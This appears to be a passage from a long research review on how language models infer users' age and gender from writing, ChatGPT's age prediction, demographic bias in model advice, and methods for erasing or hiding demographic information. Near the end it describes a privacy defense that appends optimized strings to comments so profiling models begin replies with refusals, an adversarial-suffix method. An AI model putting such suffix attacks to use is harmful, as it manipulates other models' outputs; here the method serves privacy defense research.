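| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 19% | 0% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 10% | 0% | 88% |

Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 guessed no better than chance overall. They attributed the 17-year-old's answer to an adult in 81% to 90% of sessions, usually to the 28-year-old woman. Lee's explanation is that the models took formal, hedged writing as a sign of maturity. Gender may also have contributed, because each label combined an age with a gender, and hedging is a common stereotype of women's writing. Adding labels such as 17F and 28M would help show which stereotype affected the guesses.

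Formality carries some information about age. In Sourati and colleagues' experiment, classifiers tended to attribute polished texts to older authors. But formality also depends on the reader and the occasion, and a teenager answering a teacher has good reason to write formally. When Lee added a sentence asking the models to consider that writers adapt to their audience, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84% and Claude Fable 5 got every label right. The three weakest models didn't measurably improve. Introducing the answers as part of "a community-college biology final" lowered Claude's accuracy from 94% to 69%.

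Every model did much worse without the labels. Lee counted an estimate as correct if it was within three years of 17 or if the model gave a range that included 17. Some drop was inevitable, because the labels had revealed that one writer was 17 and let the models rule out the other two. The scoring also treats a guess of 21 the same as a guess of 45. But the version without labels is closer to real use, where models aren't given a short list that includes the right answer.

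The models' stated confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude, close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek, and negative for the other three, down to −0.27 for GPT-4o. Even for Claude, confidence accounted for only about 1% of the variation in correctness. Keeping only labels given with more than 80% confidence would have retained most of DeepSeek's and discarded nearly all of Claude's. The negative correlations may not hold for other writing, because with only three texts, one that a model confidently misreads can make the correlation negative.

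Lee also told the models the right answers and asked them to explain their choices. Stereotypes came up in 68 of DeepSeek's 114 explanations, far more often than in any other model's, although DeepSeek was the least accurate. That is another reason not to take Llama's stated reasons in the chat-log study at face value. GPT-5.6 Sol refused to guess in 15 sessions, in some of them on the grounds that an anonymous writing sample isn't a reliable guide to age or gender.

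Three texts are too few to estimate a model's error rate for writers in general. Repeating the test hundreds of times shows how consistently a model misreads these three answers, but it doesn't add any writers. The texts were also chosen to go against expectations, so DeepSeek's 90% error rate doesn't measure how often it would misjudge a typical 17-year-old, and Claude's 94% accuracy isn't evidence that it is generally good at guessing age. Lee states this limit. No human readers took the test for comparison, and the signed originals are lost, so nobody can check the recorded ages against them.

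### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI already acts on guesses about age. In January 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds "general topics you talk about". Neither page mentions writing style, but both give their signals only as examples, so they don't rule it out.

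Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users in ChatGPT for Teens if they say they are 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. This version reduces graphic violence, sexual or violent role-play, risky viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it should also avoid romantic language and not imply that it has feelings. It can also steer students who want quick homework answers toward step-by-step help. In the January announcement, OpenAI wrote that it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age.

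An adult whom the system has misjudged can prove their age with a live selfie or a government ID through Persona, an outside company. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. According to the help page, Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that user's age. If a user hasn't passed a check, the prediction can change at any time, so their account may move to the teen version even after months on the adult version. OpenAI then notifies the user by email and in the app.

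To correct a wrong guess this way, users have to give a company a picture of their face or an identity document, so they lose some privacy. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had put some adults in the teen version and that users objected to verification on privacy grounds. The article doesn't establish how many adults the system misjudged.

The system also makes the opposite mistake of classifying minors as adults. It did so about 12% of the time, according to a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* puts the number of users under 18 at about 100 million a week. If the system had to identify all of them, it would miss about 12 million, but some state their real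 age, so it doesn't have to guess.

*ChatGPT for Teens*, a report by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found no sign that ChatGPT's system for detecting teenagers worked on accounts registered to adults. Testers posed as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as puberty, school lockers and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even after the testers wrote that they were 13 and its replies acknowledged that age. The system that sets an account's protections can therefore fail to act on an age that the user has stated and the chat model has acknowledged. The test involved too few accounts to give an error rate, and a week may be too short for signals that depend on long-term use.

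The 12% figure covers only minors whom the system mistakes for adults. Neither the January announcement nor the help page gives the rate at which it mistakes adults for minors. Even a low rate would affect many people, because adults greatly outnumber minors among users registered as adults.

Here is a hypothetical calculation. Suppose that a service has 1 billion users registered as adults, of whom 950 million really are adults and 50 million are minors. Its system correctly flags 88% of the minors and wrongly flags 2% of the adults:

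- minors flagged: 0.88 × 50 million = 44 million
- adults flagged: 0.02 × 950 million = 19 million
- share of flagged users who are adults: 19 / (44 + 19) = 30%

The system would correctly classify 98% of adults, yet nearly a third of the people it placed in the teen version would be adults. It would also miss 6 million minors. Flagging users on weaker evidence could catch more minors, but it would also flag more adults.

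## Do assistants answer differently because of how a user writes?

OpenAI's age prediction is a separate system that changes a ChatGPT user's settings. A chat model can also change its answers based on what it infers about the user, without the user asking it to. Researchers call this implicit personalization. It can help, as when a model explains fractions more simply to someone who seems to be a child, or do harm, as when it suggests a lower salary to a woman than to a man with the same job offer.

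To test whether a model answers groups of users differently, researchers send it the same request several times and change only the cue to the user's group, such as a first name. They need many answers to each version because chat models choose their words partly at random, so even identical prompts can get different answers.

In the OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) devised a measure that allows for this randomness. One of their examples is a request for projects for "ECE", which ChatGPT took to mean a field of either education or engineering. Suppose it suggests education projects to 60% of users with women's names and 40% of users with men's names. If one answer is picked at random from each group, the pair fits the stereotype, with education for the woman and engineering for the man, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and reverses it 0.4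 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. The net rate is 36 − 16 = 20%, which equals the difference between the groups. If the name had no effect and each meaning came up half the time, both rates would be 25% and the net rate would be zero.

A net difference shows that the cue changed the answer, but the model may not have guessed anything about the user. A cue such as a hobby also introduces a topic, which could change the answer by itself.

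### When hobbies contradict what the user said

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether models infer a user's demographic group and whether that inference affects their answers. They built 14,000 conversations from templates such as "I want to get some ___, where should I go?" They filled the blank with either a neutral item, such as water, or one stereotypically linked to a group, such as beer for men. Other templates covered food, hobbies and character traits. Each simulated user gave an introduction and then asked six questions. The introduction either stated a gender, age, race or socioeconomic status or gave no personal information. The templates kept the style constant, so only the topics could serve as cues.

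The team tested three open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). They trained linear probes on the introductions and also measured which group each model assigned the highest probability after the words "I think the gender of this user is". They then asked the models about the user directly ("What is my gender?") and indirectly, for example by asking for books or movies about people "from my background".

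When users had said nothing about themselves, the stereotyped topics hardly affected the direct answers, which named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. The internal measures changed much more. Topics associated with women significantly increased "female" readings from the probes in Llama and Gemma, but not in OLMo. The largest shifts were in the readings for race. After topics stereotypically linked to Asian people, the probe read "Asian" in 98.8% of Gemma's conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. Some indirect answers changed too. When one of these users asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

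All three models largely retained what users stated about themselves when the later topics were neutral, but stereotyped topics could override it. When the topics clashed with the user's stated gender, the probe read the wrong gender from Llama up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's indirect answers also mentioned the stereotyped gender 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often. In the paper's opening example, a man talks about clothing design and Gemma treats him as a woman.

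The probes are imperfect evidence because their predictions also drifted in neutral conversations. For Llama and Gemma, they began to classify users who had given no hint of their age as children. Comparing each stereotyped conversation with neutral ones removes some of this error. The changed answers are more convincing, but a model asked an indirect question, such as a request for books about "my background", has to guess the background or ask. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often mentioning a hobby would change the answer to an ordinary request, such as help with a cover letter.

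Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct this by steering the models' internal states toward the group the user had stated. By the end of the conversation, the stated group was the most probable one in more than 77% of cases, and in all cases for many groups. The models also mentioned the group more in their answers, and when steered too strongly, they wrote only the group's name. For users who had stated nothing, the team steered toward "no information" instead, but this failed, and the indirect answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The correction therefore depends on users disclosing their gender or age, and not every user wants the model to bring up that information more.

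### Labels, names and earlier conversations

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues other than topic, using 1,666 questions and seven chat models. Four of the cues either stated the user's gender, age or race or gave a first name typical of the group, in the user's message or in the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the chat starts). The other two began with an earlier conversation, which came either from a real person or from a chat model playing a user.

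Some questions were about what starting salary to request for a job offer, given the city and the applicant's qualifications and experience. Others were about whether to seek medical care for particular symptoms. Doctors had checked that the right answer to the medical questions didn't depend on the user's group. The table shows the average differences across the seven models, with those for medical care in percentage points.

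| Cue | Salary: 55 and over minus 18–34 | Salary: women minus men | Told to seek care: 55 and over minus 18–34 | Told to seek care: women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label in user's message | +$7,849 | −$835 | +13.1 | −0.7 |
| Label in system prompt | +$5,286 | −$772 | +10.5 | −0.9 |
| Name in user's message | +$58 | −$243 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Name in system prompt | +$78 | −$56 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
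| Real person's conversation | −$177 | −$43 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Model-written conversation | +$276 | −$29 | −1.6 | +0.5 |

A stated age changed the advice a lot, and it changed salaries by more than the $5,000 maximum given in the paper's main text. Names and real conversations changed the advice very little. Apart from the four large age differences, the only significant figure in the table is the −1.6 for model-written conversations. No difference between women and men is significant, although all six salary figures are lower for women. The gaps were often larger for users labeled non-binary. When the user's message included the label, the models told non-binary users to seek care 5.1 points more often than they told men.

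Some cues had opposite effects. When the user's message stated a gender, the models told women 2.4 percentage points more often than men that they should receive government benefits. After model-written conversations, the models told women this 1.2 points less often than men. Both differences were significant.

Weeber and colleagues also report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the cues, but these give little evidence about whether the cues produce similar differences between groups. The correlations compare the answers to all the questions at once, and a software engineer gets a higher salary figure than a museum coordinator whatever the cue, so they mostly reflect differences between questions.

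In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) measured how much each demographic cue changed a model's answer by subtracting its answer to the same question without a cue. They used 14.8 million prompts about health, pay and law with three models, including GPT-5.2. For race, the changes caused by names and by explicit labels correlated at 0.84, while those caused by earlier conversations correlated at about 0.7 with those caused by the other cues. The pattern for gender was similar.

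However, the correlation was 0.98 when the researchers kept the type of cue and changed the group from Black to White. Much of a cue's effect therefore seems to come from adding that type of text to the prompt, whichever group it indicates.

The conclusions about gender bias were also unstable. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced gender gaps in opposite directions. The test required the two gaps to differ clearly from each other, but did not require each to differ clearly from zero, so in some of these cases one of the cues may have produced no real gap. Still, someone who tested only one cue would have found a gender gap in a different direction from the majority of cues 22.6% of the time.

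### Changing the wording of the request

Adding a label, a name or an earlier conversation doesn't change the wording of the request. Tonneau and colleagues also had a model rewrite the requests in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and a native speaker reviewed the rewrites. This tests more directly how a user's writing affects the answers, but only for race.

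When asked to guess the users' race, OLMo 2 never labeled the writers of the dialect requests Black. Yet the dialect affected its answers more than those of the other two models, raising the average result by 4% and 8% on two of the tasks and lowering it by 8% on the third. A model can therefore give different advice because of wording even if it can't name the group the wording suggests. OLMo 2 might still encode a guess internally, since in the experiments with hobbies the direct answers revealed almost nothing of what the probes found. It may also have responded to simpler features of the text. A standard measure of reading difficulty, based on sentence and word length, helped predict the answers in all nine combinations of model and task.

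The same method could test for effects of gendered and age-related wording, as long as the rewritten questions matched how people in each group actually write, rather than a model's caricature of their writing.

### Identity or subject?

People's real conversations differ in both style and subject. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about pay, health, law, politics and benefits to about 34,500 conversations by people who had described themselves in a survey. Three open models answered them, and the researchers averaged the answers to 50 questions on each subject.

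Many differences between groups were statistically significant but small. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. For gender, the gap was around $100. On the yes-or-no questions, the groups got different answers to at most two questions out of 50. By contrast, the average recommended salary could differ by up to $20,000 from one person's conversation to another's.

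The subject of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did. Llama recommended higher salaries after chats about luxury travel and lower ones after chats about job searches or tight budgets. Younger users talk about job searches more, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations.

Guessing the user's gender or age is a less likely explanation, because even Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, guessed poorly. Its F1 for gender was 58.6, compared with 49.8 for always naming the most common gender. Its F1 for age was 50.5, slightly below the 52.8 for always naming the most common age group.

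The researchers also compared pairs of users directly. The table shows the average gap between Gemma's salary recommendations across all the kinds of group they studied.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

A difference in topic added $170 to $195 to the gap between two users' answers, and a difference in group added $4 to $25. But the largest part of the gap remained when the users shared both topic and group. The 22 topic categories were broad, so narrower details of the conversations may explain some of what remained.

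It is also hard to separate a chat's topic completely from the user's identity. A chat about luxury travel suggests that the user is rich, and a model might give a higher salary figure for that reason. The researchers did not test income as an attribute. Telling the models not to base advice on any user characteristics helped only with the political questions.

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when models selected posts to show people. The study compares groups of people who wrote the posts, not groups of assistant users, but it can more cleanly separate the effect of a writer's identity from that of a post's subject. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly chose 10 posts out of 100. The 10,000 posts came from 1,000 Twitter users who had reported their gender,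 age and other attributes in a survey.

Given only the text of the posts, the models favored authors aged 65 and over, whose share was 3.5 percentage points higher among selected posts than among rejected ones. The models strongly favored posts about news and social issues, which made up 48.7% of the oldest group's posts but 15.3% of those by authors aged 18 to 24. Claude and Gemini favored posts by men, while GPT-4o mini slightly favored posts by women.

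Accounting for topic, length, tone and similar features shrank the significant associations between these preferences and author groups by a median of about a third, but most of the associations remained. The remaining associations could reflect finer differences in subject, or style that the measures missed.

The models also favored different age groups depending on their instructions. The figure for age was −1.7 percentage points when they were asked for popular posts and +11.5 when they were asked for controversial ones. Telling the models each author's gender, age and other attributes changed little when they could already see likes and follower counts.

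Pagan and colleagues tested whether the models could infer these attributes from single posts. Claude mostly named the most common category, and the other two models usually refused to guess. These results give little reason to think the models selected posts by first inferring their authors' attributes. But a model that refuses to guess may still have the information, and the researchers acknowledge that a model could use information about an author without reporting it.

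### Names in real ChatGPT requests

Answers to advice questions are easy to compare when they are a single word or number, but most requests to an assistant are more open-ended. Eloundou and colleagues had six OpenAI models answer 1.1 million real first messages to ChatGPT as if the user had a typically female or male name. GPT-4o then compared the answers. Its judgments about harmful gender stereotypes correlated at 0.86 with average human ratings.

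The researchers studied GPT-4o mini most closely and found no significant difference between women's and men's names in the accuracy, clarity or overall quality of its answers. On a random sample of requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Requests to write a story had the highest rates, probably because they leave the model the most freedom. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2% on these requests, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. In a comparison of four models, the rates were 3 to 12 times higher before the final stage of training, in which developers reward answers that people prefer.

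This is good evidence that a first name alone rarely led these 2024 models to give stereotyped answers. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of writing style, because the researchers changed the name and kept the message, so a request typed by a teenage boy kept his wording under both names. Names also had almost no effect in the later comparison of cues, where a stated age had a large one. At the time of the study, ChatGPT had the user's name in only about 15% of chats.

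GPT-4o mini's stereotype rates were roughly twice as high when the user's name was in ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts from earlier chats, as when it was in the instructions that users can write for all their chats. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, a small study of GPT-4o, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) stored opinions on issues such as abortion and gun control in both features. ChatGPT's later answers to other questions leaned toward the same political side as those opinions.

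### Are the answers less accurate for some users?

The clearest evidence of worse answers concerns users' education and English proficiency. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024) placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. According to Eloundou and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 was less accurate for users with less education or weaker English. The biographies described the users, so the model didn't have to infer these traits from their writing style.

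The effect of a user's gender or age depends on the task. Weeber and colleagues asked seven models whether medical claims were true. Accuracy differed by at most 0.3 percentage points between women and men and 0.7 points between age groups, however gender or age was signaled. Users who identified themselves as non-binary in their message got answers about 1.5 points less accurate than women or men did.

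The differences were larger when users described a personal conflict and asked whether they were at fault. The models' agreement with Reddit readers' verdicts was 3.0 points lower for users labeled women than for users labeled men, and 7.1 points lower for users labeled non-binary. When names replaced the labels, the difference between women and men was only 0.1 points. The readers' verdicts are majority opinions, so lower agreement doesn't mean the models were wrong.

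### Simpler wording and different advice

Changing how an answer explains something is different from changing what it recommends. If a child asks why the sky is blue, a model can use short sentences and leave out the mathematics without saying anything false. It doesn't need to guess the user's age, because the vocabulary and the question already suggest what the user will understand. If the user is an adult who wants more detail, they can see that the answer is simple and ask for a fuller one.

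A salary recommendation leaves much less room for such an adjustment, because the test questions already stated the applicant's qualifications and experience. Weeber and colleagues suggest that the models treated older people as more experienced, but a 60-year-old with three years of relevant experience has no more of it than a 25-year-old with three years. The younger applicant sees only one figure and cannot know that the model would have recommended that an older one ask for thousands of dollars more. The same is true of career advice, where GPT-5 tends to recommend different occupations to users who mention different sports.

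Medical advice is harder to classify because a user's age or sex can affect what a symptom means. Weeber and colleagues note that extreme tiredness and nausea may not be an emergency for most men but are signs of a heart attack in many women. A model that ignored a stated sex could give worse advice. But the doctors had checked that the right answers to these test questions were the same for everyone, so the 13-point difference between age groups means the models advised either too many older users or too few younger ones to seek care.

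## Can gender and age information be removed from a model or a text?

A model with no information about a person's gender or age could not base its answers on them. Researchers have tried to remove this information from models' internal vectors and from the texts people write. Removal can serve three goals, and a method can achieve one but fail at another. Privacy means that nobody can recover the author's group. Equal accuracy means that a model makes errors equally often for different groups. Equal treatment means that changing only a person's group, for example by swapping a woman's name for a man's, does not change the answer.

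### Training against an adversary

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested adversarial training, which penalizes a network for carrying information about the author's group. Their encoder, a recurrent network, turned each tweet into a vector. A task classifier used the vector to predict whether the tweet had mentioned another user before the researchers deleted the mention. An adversary used the same vector to guess the author's gender or, in a separate run, whether the author was under 35.

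At each step, training adjusts the adversary to guess the group better and the task classifier to do the task better. It adjusts the encoder to help the task classifier and, at the same time, to hinder the adversary. The encoder and task classifier together minimize

L = L_task − λ L_group

L_task is the task classifier's loss, L_group is the adversary's loss, and λ sets the weight on hiding the group. Because of the minus sign, the total loss falls as the adversary's loss rises.

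After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, to guess the group from the encoder's vectors. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses, where chance is 50%.

| Classifier | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier, encoder trained without an adversary | 60.1 | 59.4 |
| Adversary during training | about 50 | about 50 |
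| New classifier, encoder trained with an adversary | 58.5 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed very little of the information, although the adversary's score indicated that it was gone. A new classifier's accuracy at recovering the information fell by only about two percentage points, and the task classifier's accuracy fell by about as much.

One likely reason is that the adversary trains against an encoder that changes at every step, while a new classifier trains on fixed vectors. Rare words may also contribute. In a parallel experiment on race, the tweets that new classifiers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, which the encoder had few chances to adjust. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once helped somewhat. The best of these versions reduced the new classifier's accuracy to about 54% for gender and 53% for age, but no setting worked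 best in every case.

An encoder can also defeat an adversary by making it consistently wrong. This hides nothing, because anyone can reverse the adversary's answers. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, ran into this problem and rewarded uncertainty instead. They placed a small network, the scrubber, between BERT and the task classifier, and for attributes with two groups they minimized

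L = L_task − λH

H is the entropy of the adversary's prediction, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. With two groups, a prediction of 50% for each has an entropy of 1 bit, and a prediction of 90% for one group has an entropy of 0.47 bits, whether or not that group is the correct one.

On the same collection of tweets, new classifiers recovered gender with an F1 of 68.6 and age with an F1 of 59.0 from a BERT fine-tuned only on the task. (Fine-tuning raised the gender score here, but never did in *SocioProbe*.) With the scrubber, the scores were 48.6 and 50.5, where chance is 50, and the task score hardly changed. This is much better than Elazar and Goldberg's result, but BERT is also a much stronger encoder than theirs, so the new training method may not explain all of the improvement.

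The protection also covers only the scrubber's output. Gender and age could still be predicted from the scrubber's input, BERT's vectors, with F1 scores of about 62 for each. When the scrubber was used to hide both attributes together, the scores were about 54 for each, and on other tweets race could still be predicted from its output with a score of 58.2. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that no information leaks under certain conditions, but these include an adversary that is always as good as possible, and Elazar and Goldberg's adversary was far from that.

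### Erasing a direction

Linear erasure works on the vectors of an already trained model. An early version, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to recognize the group, removes from every vector the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats this with new classifiers. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found that erasing parts of speech from BERT's vectors with 20 rounds of this method removed 360 dimensions, while their own method removed 17.

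LEACE relies on a theorem. A linear classifier trained in the usual way, for example by logistic regression, can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average vector. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. In the simplest case, where variation along the erased direction is uncorrelated with variation in other directions, its formula is

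h′ = h − ((h − μ) · v) v

Here h is a text's vector, μ is the average vector over all texts, and v is the direction from one group's average to the other's, scaled to length 1.

Suppose each text's vector has two numbers, and there are as many texts by women as by men. Half the women's texts are at (1, 2) and half at (1, −2), while all the men's are at (−1, 0). The first number reveals the author's gender, and the averages are (1, 0) for women and (−1, 0) for men. With μ = (0, 0) and v = (1, 0), the formula sets the first number to zero, which moves the women's texts to (0, 2) and (0, −2) and the men's to (0, 0). Both averages are then (0, 0), so logistic regression learns nothing about gender from these vectors.

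But the rule "a woman wrote it if the second number is far from zero" is right every time. This rule is nonlinear because it needs one cut-off above zero and another below. A small neural network could learn it, and so could the model's own later layers. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors is generally infeasible. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) describes a nonlinear method that leaks less gender information than iterative nullspace projection. However, the method hurts performance on the main task when it erases information without regard to that task.

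### Hidden groups and unequal errors

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether erasure makes a classifier fairer. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from BERT's vectors for their short biographies. Before erasure, the share of correct answers differed between women and men by 0.198, a kind of average over professions. Erasing gender reduced this gap to 0.084 and lowered overall accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing most of the improvement even though a linear classifier still couldn't detect gender in the vectors.

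A representation can contain no group information and still lead to unequal errors across groups. Suppose a model reduces each review to a plus or a minus, and 100 women and 100 men each write one review, half of them positive.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews marked plus | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Negative reviews marked plus | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| All reviews marked plus | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

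Pluses and minuses are each equally likely to belong to a woman or a man, so no classifier could recover gender from the marks. Yet the model misjudges 10% of the women's reviews and 30% of the men's. In an appendix, Elazar and Goldberg argue that hiding the group guarantees equal error rates when the data are balanced. This example meets their balance condition, but the error rates still differ, so the guarantee doesn't hold. Hiding the group makes the model answer "positive" equally often for women and men, but the model can still be wrong more often for one group.

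Experiments support this. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared adversarial training, iterative nullspace projection and several other methods on tweets and biographies, and found no correlation between how well a method hid the group and how equal its accuracy was across groups. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) had reported that removing gender from word embeddings could make a classifier less fair, although stronger removal could help.

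Erasure can do harm when the task is associated with the group. Suppose a score is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, and 80% of the women in the data are nurses but only 20% of the men. The average score is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. To make the averages equal, erasure has to lower every woman's score by 0.6 relative to the men's. A female nurse then scores 0.4 and a male nurse 1, so a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 misses every female nurse. Among nurses, who all scored 1 before erasure, the score now reveals gender perfectly.

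*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict arises whenever a binary task label is associated with a binary group label. Linear erasure then can't hide the group both overall and within each task label without also destroying the linear signal for the task. The experiments used images, but the proof applies equally to vectors that represent text. The paper's alternative erases group differences within each task label, but the group can still be partly inferred from the task label itself.

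### Equal treatment in hiring

Equal treatment requires only that the model making the decision stop using a person's group, even if another classifier could still detect it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this on chat models that screened job applicants. They gave the models the same résumé with names typical of women or men and of Black or white applicants, and instructed them in the prompt not to discriminate.

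With simple prompts, interview rates hardly differed between groups. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, the models favored women over men and Black applicants over white ones, with gaps of up to 12%. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. The models also gave written reasons, and none of those the researchers checked mentioned gender or race.

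Karvonen and Marks then changed the internal states of four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. At every token and every layer, they moved the internal state along the gender direction to the midpoint between the female and male averages, and did the same for race. The gaps fell to less than 1% in most cases and never exceeded 2.5%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. This method is close to the erasure formula above, and *MidSteer* (2026) shows that steering a concept out of a model is a special case of LEACE.

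The directions came from a separate set of artificial decisions, so their success on real résumés suggests that they were not tied to one kind of prompt. The racial direction also reduced gaps caused by mentioning a historically Black college. But the gender cues were explicit, such as names, and the study did not cover age, so it doesn't show that the method would stop a model from reacting to a feminine or youthful writing style.

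When a name is the only cue to gender, deleting it can be enough. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favored women in a Japanese hiring test. Telling the models to ignore gender didn't reduce the bias in any of them, but removing the name from the prompt eliminated almost all of it. Cues in the wording are harder to delete because they occur throughout the text.

### Rewriting the text

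People who post online can't change the model that someone else uses to profile them, so for privacy they have to change their text. Polishing a text with a chat model removes many signs of age as a side effect. Yan, Liang and colleagues rewrite texts specifically to block profiling in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (February 2026).

The rewriting method TRACE uses one model to predict an attribute of the writer and explain the prediction step by step. A program also picks out the words that had the highest attention weights in a Llama model just before its prediction. A second model then makes the revealing passages vaguer, for example by changing "my husband and I" to "my partner and I". The process repeats up to five times and stops early if the prediction becomes uncertain or the text no longer changes.

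The main test used artificial Reddit comments. The table shows how often Llama 2 13B guessed correctly before and after rewriting.

| Attribute | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 79% | 53% |
| Age | 36% | 24% |
| Location | 74% | 7% |

For gender, 53% is about chance. The percentages imply only 53 comments for gender and 55 for age, so the fall for age amounts to seven comments. Across all eight attributes, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71% to 28%, and from 79% to 30% on a set of real Reddit comments.

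The rewriting loses some meaning. A model scored TRACE's texts 81 to 87 out of 100 for readability, preservation of meaning and absence of invented content, compared with 88 to 92 for an earlier method that hid less. In one example, a man remembers his teenage love of "Bond and those Connery movies" and imagines himself, "a bloke in Montreal", in the role. After rewriting, he loved "those famous movies and the classics" and was "a person in a city". The guess of his gender changed from male to female, but other Bond fans could no longer tell which films he meant. Much of the protection here comes from removing topics and facts, and the experiments don't show how much a neutral style alone would achieve.

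The attacking models were not trained on rewritten texts. As with polished drafts, a classifier trained on rewritten comments by known authors might recover more information about the authors, as Elazar and Goldberg's new classifier did from altered vectors.

The second part of the defense adds a string of words to the end of the comment. A program replaces random pieces of the string and keeps changes that make the attacking model more likely to begin its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize". This reduced the share of attributes that Llama 3.1 8B guessed correctly from 57% to zero. But the search needs access to a model's output probabilities, so Yan and colleagues could use it only against open models. The original comment also remains intact, so a human reader could ignore the added words. When GPT-4o first removed text that looked odd, Llama 3.1's accuracy went back up to 34%.

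## When is it fair to condition a model on gender or age?

One response to unequal treatment is to erase gender and age from a model, and another is to let the model use them openly. Conditioning a model on gender or age means making its output depend on the user's group, whether the user has stated that group or a program has guessed it. A model without conditioning still has a default way of writing and answering, which may suit one group better than another.

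### Better service for people the default doesn't suit

*The Importance of Modeling Social Factors of Language* (Hovy and Yang, 2021) argues that language technology falls short of human ability because it focuses on the information in a text and ignores the social side of language. *Socially Aware Language Technologies*, a later paper by Yang, Hovy and colleagues, attributes several problems of large language models, including bias, to the same neglect.

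Their argument is about social context in general, and gender and age are only part of that. People write differently to a boss than to a friend, whatever their age. The practical gains from group labels have also been small. When Welch and colleagues gave their model four facts about each Reddit author, perplexity fell from 100.9 to 97.8 for women and from 113.5 to 109.2 for men. It also fell for users both under and over 30, so improving predictions for one group didn't make them worse for another.

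Knoeferle and colleagues describe an experiment in which users of a smart-home assistant received help prompts at different times. Early help with the specific task made it easier for older users to adapt to what the system could do, while the timing made no difference to how younger users interacted with it. But a designer could give everyone early help without knowing their ages, unless younger users found it annoying.

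Even a rule for older users would suit only some of them. In another study that Knoeferle and colleagues cite, some older people chatted to a spoken dialogue system as if it were human, while others gave it short commands.

### Noticing real differences

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue more narrowly that a fair model must sometimes recognize differences between groups. For example, the US military draft has applied to men but not women. Claude missed a similar difference when it answered that military fitness requirements were the same for both. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded models for treating groups alike.

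Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer singles out one group in half of them and treats both groups the same in the other half. Some questions are factual, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. Others depend on values, such as whether to make a special effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts. The researchers accept that people may reject those values.

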